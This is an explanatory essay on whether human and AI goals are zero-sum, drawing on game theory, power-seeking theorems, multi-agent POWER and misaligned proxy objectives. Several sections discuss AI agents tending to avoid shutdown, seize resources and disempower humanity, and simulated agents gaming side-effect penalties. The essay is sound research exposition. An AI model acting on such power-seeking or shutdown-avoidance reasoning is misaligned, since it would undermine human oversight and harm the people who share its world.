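# Does sharing an environment make conflict between human and AI goals zero-sum?

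## What zero-sum means when agents share a world

In a zero-sum game, the parties' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is a standard example. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is used in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because people and an AI with different goals may want the same land, energy or computers, and the AI might succeed at people's expense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines one source of this worry, the argument that capable AI agents will pursue power over humanity because power helps with a wide range of final goals. Whether an AI's gain has to be people's loss is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the two sides want as well as on what they share.

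### Opposed, mixed and common interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places strategic situations on a scale from pure common interest, where anything that raises one party's payoff also raises the other's, to pure conflict, where it lowers the other's. The broad middle consists of mixed-motive games, in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide. An AI that wants exactly what its user wants sits at the common-interest end.

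Two parties can want "the same thing" and still be rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Teammates who win or lose a prize together have identical goals, while two contestants who each want the prize for themselves have symmetric goals, and only one can win.

A zero-sum game requires each party to rank all the outcomes in exactly the reverse of the other's order. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the simplest games, which have two players with two options each. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count gives every ranking the same weight, so it does not show how common pure conflict is in real disputes, but Hammond and colleagues also judge that most real strategic interactions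 involve a mix of common and conflicting interests. An AI that merely does not care about people is not in a zero-sum game with them if two outcomes serve its goal equally well and people prefer one of them.

### Payoffs are utilities, not plots of land

Demski (2020), in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, points out that the payoffs in a game are utilities, numbers that represent a party's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between them. Theft is therefore not zero-sum merely because goods only change hands, as everyday speech has it. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Demski's example is matching pennies, in which Alice wins if two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. If Alice's numbers are multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when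 Bob wins, although neither player's preferences have changed, so the constant total depends on the choice of units. Whatever the units, if each outcome is plotted as a point with one party's utility on each axis, all the points in a zero-sum game lie on one straight line that slopes downwards.

Suppose people and an AI divide ten plots of land. Land is a rival resource, meaning one party cannot use a plot while the other is using it. If both sides value every plot equally, each side's utility is the number of plots it holds. The two utilities always add up to ten, so the game is constant-sum.

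Now suppose people want only four plots. Their utility rises with each plot up to the fourth and then stays at 4, while the AI still wants as many as it can get.

| Split (people–AI) | People's utility | AI's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6–4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4–6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3–7 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 0–10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

There are still ten plots, so every plot the AI gains is one that people give up. Yet moving from 6–4 to 4–6 helps the AI without hurting people, which makes it a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Below four plots, every transfer hurts people. (If two plots had been lying fallow, the AI could have taken them without any transfer. Resources that nobody is using yet are called slack.) Commenters on Demski's essay arrive at the useful habit of saying what a situation is zero-sum *in*. The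 division here is zero-sum in land, but it is not a zero-sum game.

From 4–6 downwards the total stays at ten, and the two sides look like pure opponents. The same thing happens in any two-party game once no Pareto improvement is left, because neither side can then gain unless the other loses. Demski finds this pattern in John Nash's model of bargaining, where the parties first commit to threats and then make demands. The demands lead to an outcome with no Pareto improvement left, so the choice of threats only decides which trade-off the parties reach. Taken alone, that stage is as adversarial as a zero-sum game. Someone who saw only the haggling over the last four plots would see a fight over a fixed total and miss the two plots that had already changed hands without loss to either side.

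An outcome can be bad for people even when no Pareto improvement is possible. The 0–10 split allows no Pareto improvement, and neither does the 4–6 split. Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. By that definition, an AI that takes all ten plots without waste has caused no conflict.

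Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, considered mixed strategies, which pick actions at random with fixed probabilities. They proved that a two-player game is a rescaled zero-sum game if no switch from one pair of mixed strategies to another helps one player without hurting the other. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the result to a much wider class of games. They also warn that a game can be fully opposed in its plain outcomes but not once the players may randomise.

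To illustrate the warning with the ten plots, suppose each side values extra land less and less, so that its utility is the square root of its number of plots. Any change in how the land is divided then helps one side and hurts the other. But a coin toss for all the land gives each side an expected utility of about 1.6, half the square root of ten, while an even split gives each about 2.2 for certain. Both sides therefore prefer the even split to the toss, even though they rank the certain divisions in opposite order.

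Some parties can also lose when total resources grow. *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of one party gaining $5 while another loses $2. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead. For compensation to leave everyone better off, the winner's gains must be transferable and divisible, the parties must know how much each has won or lost, and the winner must be able to commit in advance to paying. Commitment is the hardest of these conditions to meet when the winner is a powerful AI, because it may have no reason to pay once it has won.

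### What each side can still achieve

The utilities at the end are enough to describe the division of ten plots. Models in which agents act over time need more terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as who holds which plot. An *action* takes the world to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to what happens. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

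These pieces give a precise meaning to "how well placed" an agent is. Its attainable utility is the most it can expect to achieve of its goal from a given state, given how others act. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, identify it with what reinforcement learning calls the optimal value function. For a state *s* and rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on,

V(*s*) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

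The maximum is over the agent's own policies only. When people and an AI share a world, the AI's policy is part of the environment in which people choose their best plan, so changing the AI's behaviour can raise or lower people's attainable utility before they do anything.

The answer also depends on what people want. When the split moves from 6–4 to 4–6, people who want four plots lose no attainable utility, but people who wanted six would lose a third of theirs. POWER, a formal measure that averages over many possible goals, can therefore fall even when people lose nothing under their actual goal.

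People's attainable utility can differ from the utility they end up with. In the next table, each side either farms or arms itself, and each cell lists people's payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI farms | AI arms |
|---|---|---|
| **People farm** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **People arm** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the AI farms, people can get as much as 6 by arming, even if they choose to farm and get 5. If the AI arms, they can get at most 2, so its decision to arm cuts their attainable utility from 6 to 2. Both sides arming is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing its own policy alone. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides would do better if both farmed, but they still end up hurting each other.

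Mixed-motive games can also have several equilibria. As Krzysztof Apt's lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* explain, each player may then choose its part of a different equilibrium, and the combination may not be an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because any player's part of one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's part of any other. Parties that can gain from each other therefore often need some understanding between them, which opponents in a zero-sum game do not need.

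### Three questions with different answers

Arguments about AI and conflict often conflate three questions: whether the game is zero-sum, whether the AI's best plan lowers the utility people can attain, and whether some feasible outcome leaves both sides better off than the baseline. The baseline is the situation used to judge whether an outcome is a gain or a loss for each side.

In the table below, the AI chooses among three plans, and the baseline is an inactive AI. People have no moves of their own, which keeps the table small. Their attainable utility is therefore the first number in whichever cell the AI picks.

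| Situation | AI does nothing | AI works with people | AI takes land | Zero-sum? | Does the AI's best plan lower people's attainable utility? | Does some outcome beat inaction for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work yields nothing | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 2, 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint work pays, and the AI can farm alone | 6, 4 | 7, 6 | 2, 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work pays, but the AI cannot farm alone | 6, 4 | 7, 6 | 2, 3 | No | No | Yes |
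| Joint work wastes effort | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 2, 8 | No | Yes | No |

The two situations in which joint work benefits both sides offer the same mutual gain and differ only in the AI's payoff from taking land. An AI that can farm alone takes the land, because that gives it 8 rather than the 6 it would get from joint work, and people's payoff falls from 6 to 2. An AI that needs people's labour works with them, and their payoff rises to 7. Neither game is zero-sum, so knowing that would not be enough to predict which outcome to expect.

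When joint work wastes effort, the only reason the game isn't zero-sum is that both sides can lose together, which is no reassurance to people. A zero-sum game also doesn't always harm people. If the AI's best plan is already to do nothing, people keep what they had.

### Gains and losses against what?

The last two questions both need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. A reader's comment under Demski's essay gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to split the bar, positive-sum if neither would have had one, and negative-sum if each would have had a bar anyway.

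If the people who want four plots end up with three while the AI holds seven, their utility is 3. The figures below are invented, but each baseline is useful in some model of people and AI.

| Baseline | What people would have had | Their utility | The 3–7 split then counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | All ten plots | 4 | A loss of 1 |
| Inactive AI | Three plots, with halted machines standing on the other seven | 3 | No change |
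| Randomly acting AI | Two plots on average, as machines wander about | 2 | A gain of 1 |
| Failed bargaining | One plot, after a fight | 1 | A gain of 2 |

Anyone deciding whether to build an AI would naturally compare the result with a world that has no AI. This comparison provides a baseline for people but not for the AI, which does not exist in that world, so it cannot straightforwardly show that both sides gained.

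An inactive AI is easier to handle in a simulation, where the designer can include an action that does nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied inaction as a baseline in a method for discouraging an AI from disrupting its surroundings, and found that it can create bad incentives. In one of their small simulated worlds, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. An agent penalized for such departures has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Their remedy compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and includes the delayed effects of both.

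Measuring changes against the world's starting state also counts changes the AI didn't cause, although this choice looks simpler. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent penalized for such changes takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat.

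A randomly acting AI is also useful as a baseline, because any machine that moves about a shared space will get in people's way to some extent. Comparing it with an AI that pursues a goal separates the harm caused by that pursuit from the harm caused by mere presence.

In models of negotiation, the usual baseline is what each party would get if bargaining failed, called its disagreement point. Unlike the starting state, this baseline can change with the parties' threats. If an AI could leave people with nothing when talks broke down, even a split that gave people 1 and the AI 9 would count as a gain for people.

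## Theorems on power, for one agent and for two

Attainable utility measures how well placed an agent is to pursue one goal. When an AI's goal is unknown, attainable utility can be averaged over many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined POWER as this kind of average and used it to study instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same means, such as resources and survival. If this is true of means that people also need, an AI could become people's rival even if its final goal has nothing to do with them.

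### One agent and its options

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a model in which one agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends only on the state it is in. They leave the reward function open and draw it from a probability distribution. The POWER of a state *s* is then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [V(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

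where V(*s*) is the agent's attainable utility from *s* under *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can do nothing about that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted sum into a reward per step. Without it, the number would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent can move to any of *k* new states and stay there permanently, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent will pick the best state and collect its reward at every later step, so its POWER equals the expected value of the best of *k* draws. The probability that all *k* draws fall below a number *x* between 0 and 1 is *x*ᵏ, so the expected value of the best draw is the integral of 1 − *x*ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is *k*/(*k* + 1).

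An agent with three options has a POWER of 0.75. If another agent takes one of these options away, the first agent's POWER falls to 0.67. If the other agent instead adds a fourth option, for example by building a bridge to an island, it rises to 0.80. The other agent may be pursuing its own goal in both cases, so the definition of POWER alone is not enough to tell whether its success comes at the first agent's expense.

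The fall from 0.75 to 0.67 is an average over all goals. For two thirds of them, the lost option was not the best one, so the agent loses nothing. For the other third, the agent loses 0.25 on average. The loss is smaller when the agent starts with more options. With a hundred, losing one reduces POWER by only about 0.0001.

Partial access to a state also adds to an agent's POWER. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in one of two states but can be in the other only every second step. At γ = 0.9 its POWER is 0.59, between 0.50 for a single option and 0.67 for two fully available ones.

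### What holds for most goals

POWER is an average, so it depends on the distribution over reward functions. If all the probability is on a function that gives reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that still hold when rewards are reassigned among the states.

Suppose a robot can shut itself down, or stay on and then settle in either a workshop or a garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. More generally, whenever an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the workshop produces an assignment that makes staying on best, so shutdown can't be best in more than half of the assignments.

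In the theorems, "most" means that among the reshuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The region with more options must contain a copy of the smaller region, so that after relabelling states, the agent can do everything there that it could have done in the smaller one. Having more options is not enough. For the larger region to be the optimal choice under most reward functions, the agent must also face a fork where it can reach the states on either side only by taking one of the two branches. For the matching claim about POWER, the smaller branch must not lead back to the fork.

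When these conditions hold, the results cover every discount factor. But the conditions are hard to satisfy, so Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies more widely, to agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For these agents, we only need to compare the states where they can end up. Suppose, for example, that we replace the usual score in the video game Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards but keep the rules of movement. Under most reward functions, running straight into a ghost is still a bad idea, because being eaten leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach.

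The optimal choice does not always lead to the state with more POWER. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east leads to one with 0.67, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of goals. From the north the agent can reach both of the north-eastern end states and one more, but the northern route to those two is longer. The theorems also concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and Turner and colleagues point out that the policies AI systems learn in practice are rarely optimal.

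### From more options to other people's options

These theorems do not model people, except perhaps as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents present, but they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. In terms of the options above, they proved that agents tend to prefer three options to two, but not that the third has to be taken from someone else.

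Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), had already argued informally for the missing step. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* imagines an ogre and a giant who each want as much power as possible. Their reward functions are identical, but they don't share a goal, because each wants the power for itself. Most of what the ogre might want to do needs resources, and the giant will withhold them to protect its own power. Only one of them can be king, and the ogre can therefore gain by dethroning the giant.

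The conjecture is that goals out of line with people's tend to have optimal policies that cause a catastrophe, because of the incentive to seek power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys agents' ability to get what they want. TurnTrout allows for exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is harmless, and a goal of hurting people is harmful for reasons other than power.

The commenter Joe Collman warned that readers could take the wording too strongly. By analogy, people teleported to the Moon tend to die for lack of oxygen, but oxygen alone would not save them. He suggested the narrower claim that if an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason, except where the goal is deliberate harm. That claim leaves open how many goals have catastrophic optimal policies.

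The ogre and the giant are also a special case, because neither can ever have enough. TurnTrout replies that agents that are not pure power-seekers usually compete for resources in the same way. Whether they do depends on how much each side wants and how much is available. People who want four plots of land out of ten have no reason to overthrow a neighbour who uses the other six, unless they fear what the neighbour will do next.

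### When is power rivalrous?

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, with no rewards along the way. Each strategy available to the agent from a given position produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

On the simplest of his four definitions, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. On a stricter definition, the better position must widen the range in every direction, so that the agent can improve its odds whatever it wants. Almost every agent will choose such a position. Money, energy and computing power may come close to having this effect. (The remaining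 two definitions allow for a relabelling of outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do with states.)

Many positions cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving each of the others at 1/5. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

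| Agent | Utilities of the outcomes | Ruling one out | Raising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Likewise, if an AI's actions move people from one of these positions to the other, whether they are worse off depends on how easily they are pleased. Both problems shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position.

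Tarsney then asks when power is rivalrous, so that seeking it for oneself means taking it from others. In his example, friends order a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend can therefore bring about any order, so everyone has absolute power at once. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, since one can then be sure of an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. He leaves the exact conditions to future work.

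One reply is that rivalry requires not only different wishes and stubbornness but also something the parties have to decide or use together. If each friend orders a separate pizza, they can all have exactly what they want, however stubborn they are.

The pizza example is less reassuring than it looks because it takes the friends' dispositions as given. A friend who could veto the order but never would doesn't reduce the others' power. People who live alongside a much stronger AI might have a great deal of power in this sense, but only as long as the AI remained willing to let them have their way.

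### Does wanting power mean taking it from people?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish what the case for catastrophe needs, which is that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. That claim is much stronger than the claim that power is useful for many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

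Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not show that an agent would try to disempower people. They support the claim that an agent will tend to avoid being shut down, which matters mainly if the agent is already trying to disempower people. Gaining POWER only puts an agent in a better position to reach its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

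He also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to keep AIs out of trouble. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all of Dreamland about as much as a single shutdown state, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

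Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffled rewards reveal little about the rewards an agent will really have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make it any more likely. An AI with a good capacity for moral learning might be just as reliable.

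A defender of the worry can concede the point about counting and rely on Tarsney's result about resources. If more computing power improves an AI's odds of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the AI has a reason to acquire it, and this argument involves no reshuffling. The worry also doesn't require most possible AIs to go to extremes. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power is more than enough to worry about.

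Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes produce unintended goals, but doubts that they would be bad enough. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an AI would behave with real power.

This reply makes it plausible that an AI would want more resources. It does not show that the AI would take them from people, since buying computers may be cheaper and safer than seizing them.

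### A measure of power for several players

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, used a Bayesian game to study power among several agents.

1. Each player *i* learns its type *t*ᵢ, which determines its goal. The types come from a probability distribution that all the players know.
2. All players choose their actions at the same time. Player *i*'s strategy σᵢ assigns an action, or a random mixture of actions, to each type that the player might have.
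3. Player *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ(*t*, *a*), which depends on the types *t* and on everyone's actions *a*.

Let *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) be the reward that player *i* can expect from action *a*ᵢ when its type is *t*ᵢ and all the others keep to their strategies. If σ stands for the strategies of all the players together, then

POWER(*i*, σ) = the average, over types *t*ᵢ, of the maximum over *a*ᵢ of *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

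As in the single-agent case, POWER is the best the agent can do, averaged over the goals it might have. It now depends on the other players' strategies, where before it depended on the state. The formula does not include player *i*'s own strategy, so a player's mistakes do not reduce its POWER.

Turner at first thought of power as what a player can enforce against the others' best efforts to stop it. The definition that he and Stavrianos adopted instead measures what a player can achieve given how the others actually behave, as Tarsney's account does in the case of the meek friends.

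### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos proved that if the players' rewards add up to a constant *c* for all types and actions, then their POWER adds up to at least *c*. It adds up to exactly *c* if and only if the strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium. In a Bayesian game, a Nash equilibrium means that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' for every type the player might have.

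1. For any type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, because a maximum is never smaller than an average.
2. Averaging over types, each player's POWER is at least as large as the reward the player can expect under σ.
3. Adding up over the players, total POWER is at least as large as the total expected reward. That total is *c*, since the rewards always add up to *c*.
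4. The two totals are equal only if no player has a gap in step 1. All the strategies are then best responses, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium there are no gaps.

The excess over *c* is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by correcting its own mistakes while the others kept their strategies the same.

Matching pennies, which Alice wins if the coins match, illustrates this. This time the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so *c* is 0. In a coordination game, by contrast, both players get 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Each cell lists Alice's figure first.

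| How they play | Matching pennies: rewards | Matching pennies: POWER | Coordination: rewards | Coordination: POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1, −1 | 1, 1 (total 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 (total 2) |
| Alice plays heads, Bob tails | −1, 1 | 1, 1 (total 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (total 2) |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (total 0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ (total 1) |

If both always play heads in matching pennies, Alice wins, but Bob could win by switching to tails. Each has the power to win against the other's current play, so their total power is 2 even though they cannot both win. At the equilibrium, where both toss fair coins, neither can expect to do better than break even, so the total falls to 0.

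In an intermediate case, where both play heads three times out of four, each has a POWER of 0.5. If Bob improves his play by tossing a fair coin, his own POWER stays at 0.5 and Alice's drops to 0, because she can no longer exploit his mistake. Stavrianos uses the term "power-scarcity" for the general pattern that, in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. He connects it with the catastrophic convergence conjecture, according to which agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

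In the coordination game, by contrast, both players can gain POWER. If both start by tossing fair coins and Alice switches to always playing heads, Bob's POWER rises from ½ to 1. If Bob then makes the same switch, Alice's POWER also rises from ½ to 1. The game is in equilibrium when both players always play heads and also when both toss fair coins, so total POWER can differ between equilibria when the rewards do not have a constant sum.

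Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of the highest POWER each could have. The two fair coins are a counterexample unless we assume that the players coordinate, since the total there is 1 rather than 2. Players also cannot always use their POWER at the same time. If Alice plays heads and Bob plays tails, either could fix the mismatch by switching alone, but if both switch, their choices still don't match.

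### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if people and an AI are in a constant-sum game, so it cannot help settle the dispute over whether they are. If some land lies fallow, or if people want only four plots, total POWER at equilibrium can rise or fall.

Constant-sum games also exclude the case that worries people most, an AI whose goal is unrelated to theirs. Suppose each player's goal is drawn independently, and each player's reward depends only on its own goal and everyone's actions. Changing the AI's goal then doesn't change people's reward for any given set of actions. In a constant-sum game, the AI's reward can't change either, so the draw makes no difference to what the AI wants. Goals can vary in such a game only if people's goals change with the AI's so that the two stay exactly opposed. To study unrelated goals, researchers have to compute POWER case by case,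 as later simulations of a human and an AI in a small shared world do.

In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected reward, and at equilibrium a player's POWER equals that reward. The theorem therefore does not describe power passing from one side to the other, even between players with directly opposed goals. As long as both sides play well, an AI can gain POWER at people's expense only if the game itself changes, for example because the AI begins the next round with more land. The model has only one round, so it cannot represent the gradual accumulation of resources that Turner and colleagues had in mind.

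Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games that move through a series of states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) later measured the power of people who share such a game with a robot. The robot has no goal of its own and acts to increase this measure, so the model is about how an AI could support people's power rather than about rivalry between different goals.

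Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's post, which treats a reward function as a description of what an agent wants. Turner now considers this a misconception about trained AI systems in general, because rewards during training shape an AI's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal.

A reader of the original post raised a different complaint, that the result was obvious. Better play in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want, and the reader did not think the formal version added any insight. Turner replied that he had expected the players' POWER always to add up to the constant, and at first did not believe the theorem. He also valued that the proof used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. After the exchange, the reader was a little more enthusiastic.

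The reader has a point about the mathematics, since the proof relies on little more than the fact that a maximum is at least as large as an average. The definition is more useful because it also applies to games that are not constant-sum. Stavrianos described a spectrum with constant-sum games at one end and games with identical rewards at the other, and hoped to relate the scarcity of power to how similar the players' rewards are.

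### Measuring how far players' interests agree

In June 2021 he and Turner followed up with a search for a measure of alignment between players. They started from two inequalities that hold in any game:

the players' actual total reward ≤ the highest total they could reach together ≤ the sum of the highest rewards each could reach separately

A gap on the left means the players have failed to coordinate, and a gap on the right means they cannot all have their favourite outcome at once. The two authors proposed the size of the right-hand gap, with a minus sign, as a measure of alignment. In the coordination game, the players can reach a total of 2, and their separate bests also add up to 2, so the measure is 0 and they are fully aligned. In matching pennies, the total is always 0 but the separate bests add up to 2, so the measure is −2.

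The same calculation applies to the earlier game in which people and an AI each choose to farm or to arm. If both arm, their payoffs total 4, compared with 10 if both farm. Adding each side's highest possible payoff gives 12. So when both arm, they lose 6 because they fail to coordinate and only 2 because their interests differ.

The measure for this game is −2, the same as for matching pennies, although this game offers a large mutual gain and matching pennies offers none. The paper notes a similar tie between matching pennies and a prisoner's dilemma, and attributes it to the arbitrary size of the payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs in matching pennies by ten would change the measure to −20 without changing anyone's preferences. A single wonderful but implausible outcome, such as winning a lottery, can shift it just as much. The paper does not claim to have found the one correct measure, and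 it lists the measure's connection with power-scarcity among its open questions.

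## An objective that leaves out part of what people value

A single measure of alignment can hide how two sides' interests overlap. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied one kind of overlap, in which an AI pursues some of the things people value and ignores the rest, while all of them depend on the same limited resources. Such an AI can help people at first and harm them later without its goal changing.

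### Two goods and one stock

Suppose people value two goods, in amounts *a* and *b*. There are ten units of resources, and each unit of either good uses one, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed 10. Neither amount can be negative. People's utility is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of a good is worth less to them than the last. The AI values only *a*. At the start there are two units of each good, and six units of resources are unused.

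| Stage | *a* | *b* | Slack | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| The AI has used up the slack | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| The AI has taken half of *b* | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| The AI has taken all of *b* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

While there is slack, the AI uses it to increase *a*, and both sides gain. At (8, 2) the shared constraint binds, and the AI can then increase *a* only by reducing *b*. A little more *b* is worth twice as much to people there as a little more *a*, so every further shift from *b* to *a* leaves them worse off.

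The two sides' interests can still align when the constraint binds. If the starting point had been (2, 8), with no slack, the AI would still have helped people by shifting resources from *b* to *a* until their utility peaked at 4.47 at (5, 5). The harm begins when, at the margin, the *b* people lose is worth more to them than the *a* they gain. Starting from (2, 2), this is already true when the slack runs out.

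Whether people lose overall depends on the baseline. Their final utility of 3.16 is lower than the 4.24 they had at (8, 2) but higher than the 2.83 they started with. If they had started at (3, 3), with a utility of 3.46, they would have ended up worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

### The general result

The full model has any number of attributes, such as health or clean air. A state *s* lists the amount of each. A state is feasible if no attribute is below its own floor and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. People's utility *U* is also continuous and increases with every attribute. The AI maximises a proxy objective, which depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. It moves the world through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value. People can change the world only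 through the AI.

By the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the AI's score, so the state could not have been final.

An objective that leaves out part of what people value need not be bad for them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, people's utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the AI values only *y*. Every unit that the AI moves from *x* to *y* raises people's utility by 1.

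The second theorem gives the condition under which people's utility can fall without limit. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and give people at least *u* is compact. Compact here means closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than *u*. The condition does not depend on the floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every level *u* and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that people's utility ends up at *u* or below.

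The proof that the condition leads to such losses goes as follows.

1. Pick a level *u*, however low, and consider only the feasible states that give people at least *u*. Because the set is compact, the proxy has a highest score on it, *M*. (If there are no such states, people are below *u* already.)
2. Start from the state that scores *M* and lower an omitted attribute a little. The proxy score stays the same, and some resources become free. Spend them on an attribute in the proxy. This step needs a low floor, or there may be no room to lower the omitted attribute.
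3. The new state scores more than *M*. It must therefore give people less than *u*, since *M* was the best score among states that give them *u* or more.
4. The AI's score approaches the highest feasible value, which is above *M*. Once the score is above *M* for good, people's utility stays below *u*.

Conversely, they show that if the set is not compact for some *u*, the AI can push some proxy to its maximum while people's utility keeps returning to *u* or more.

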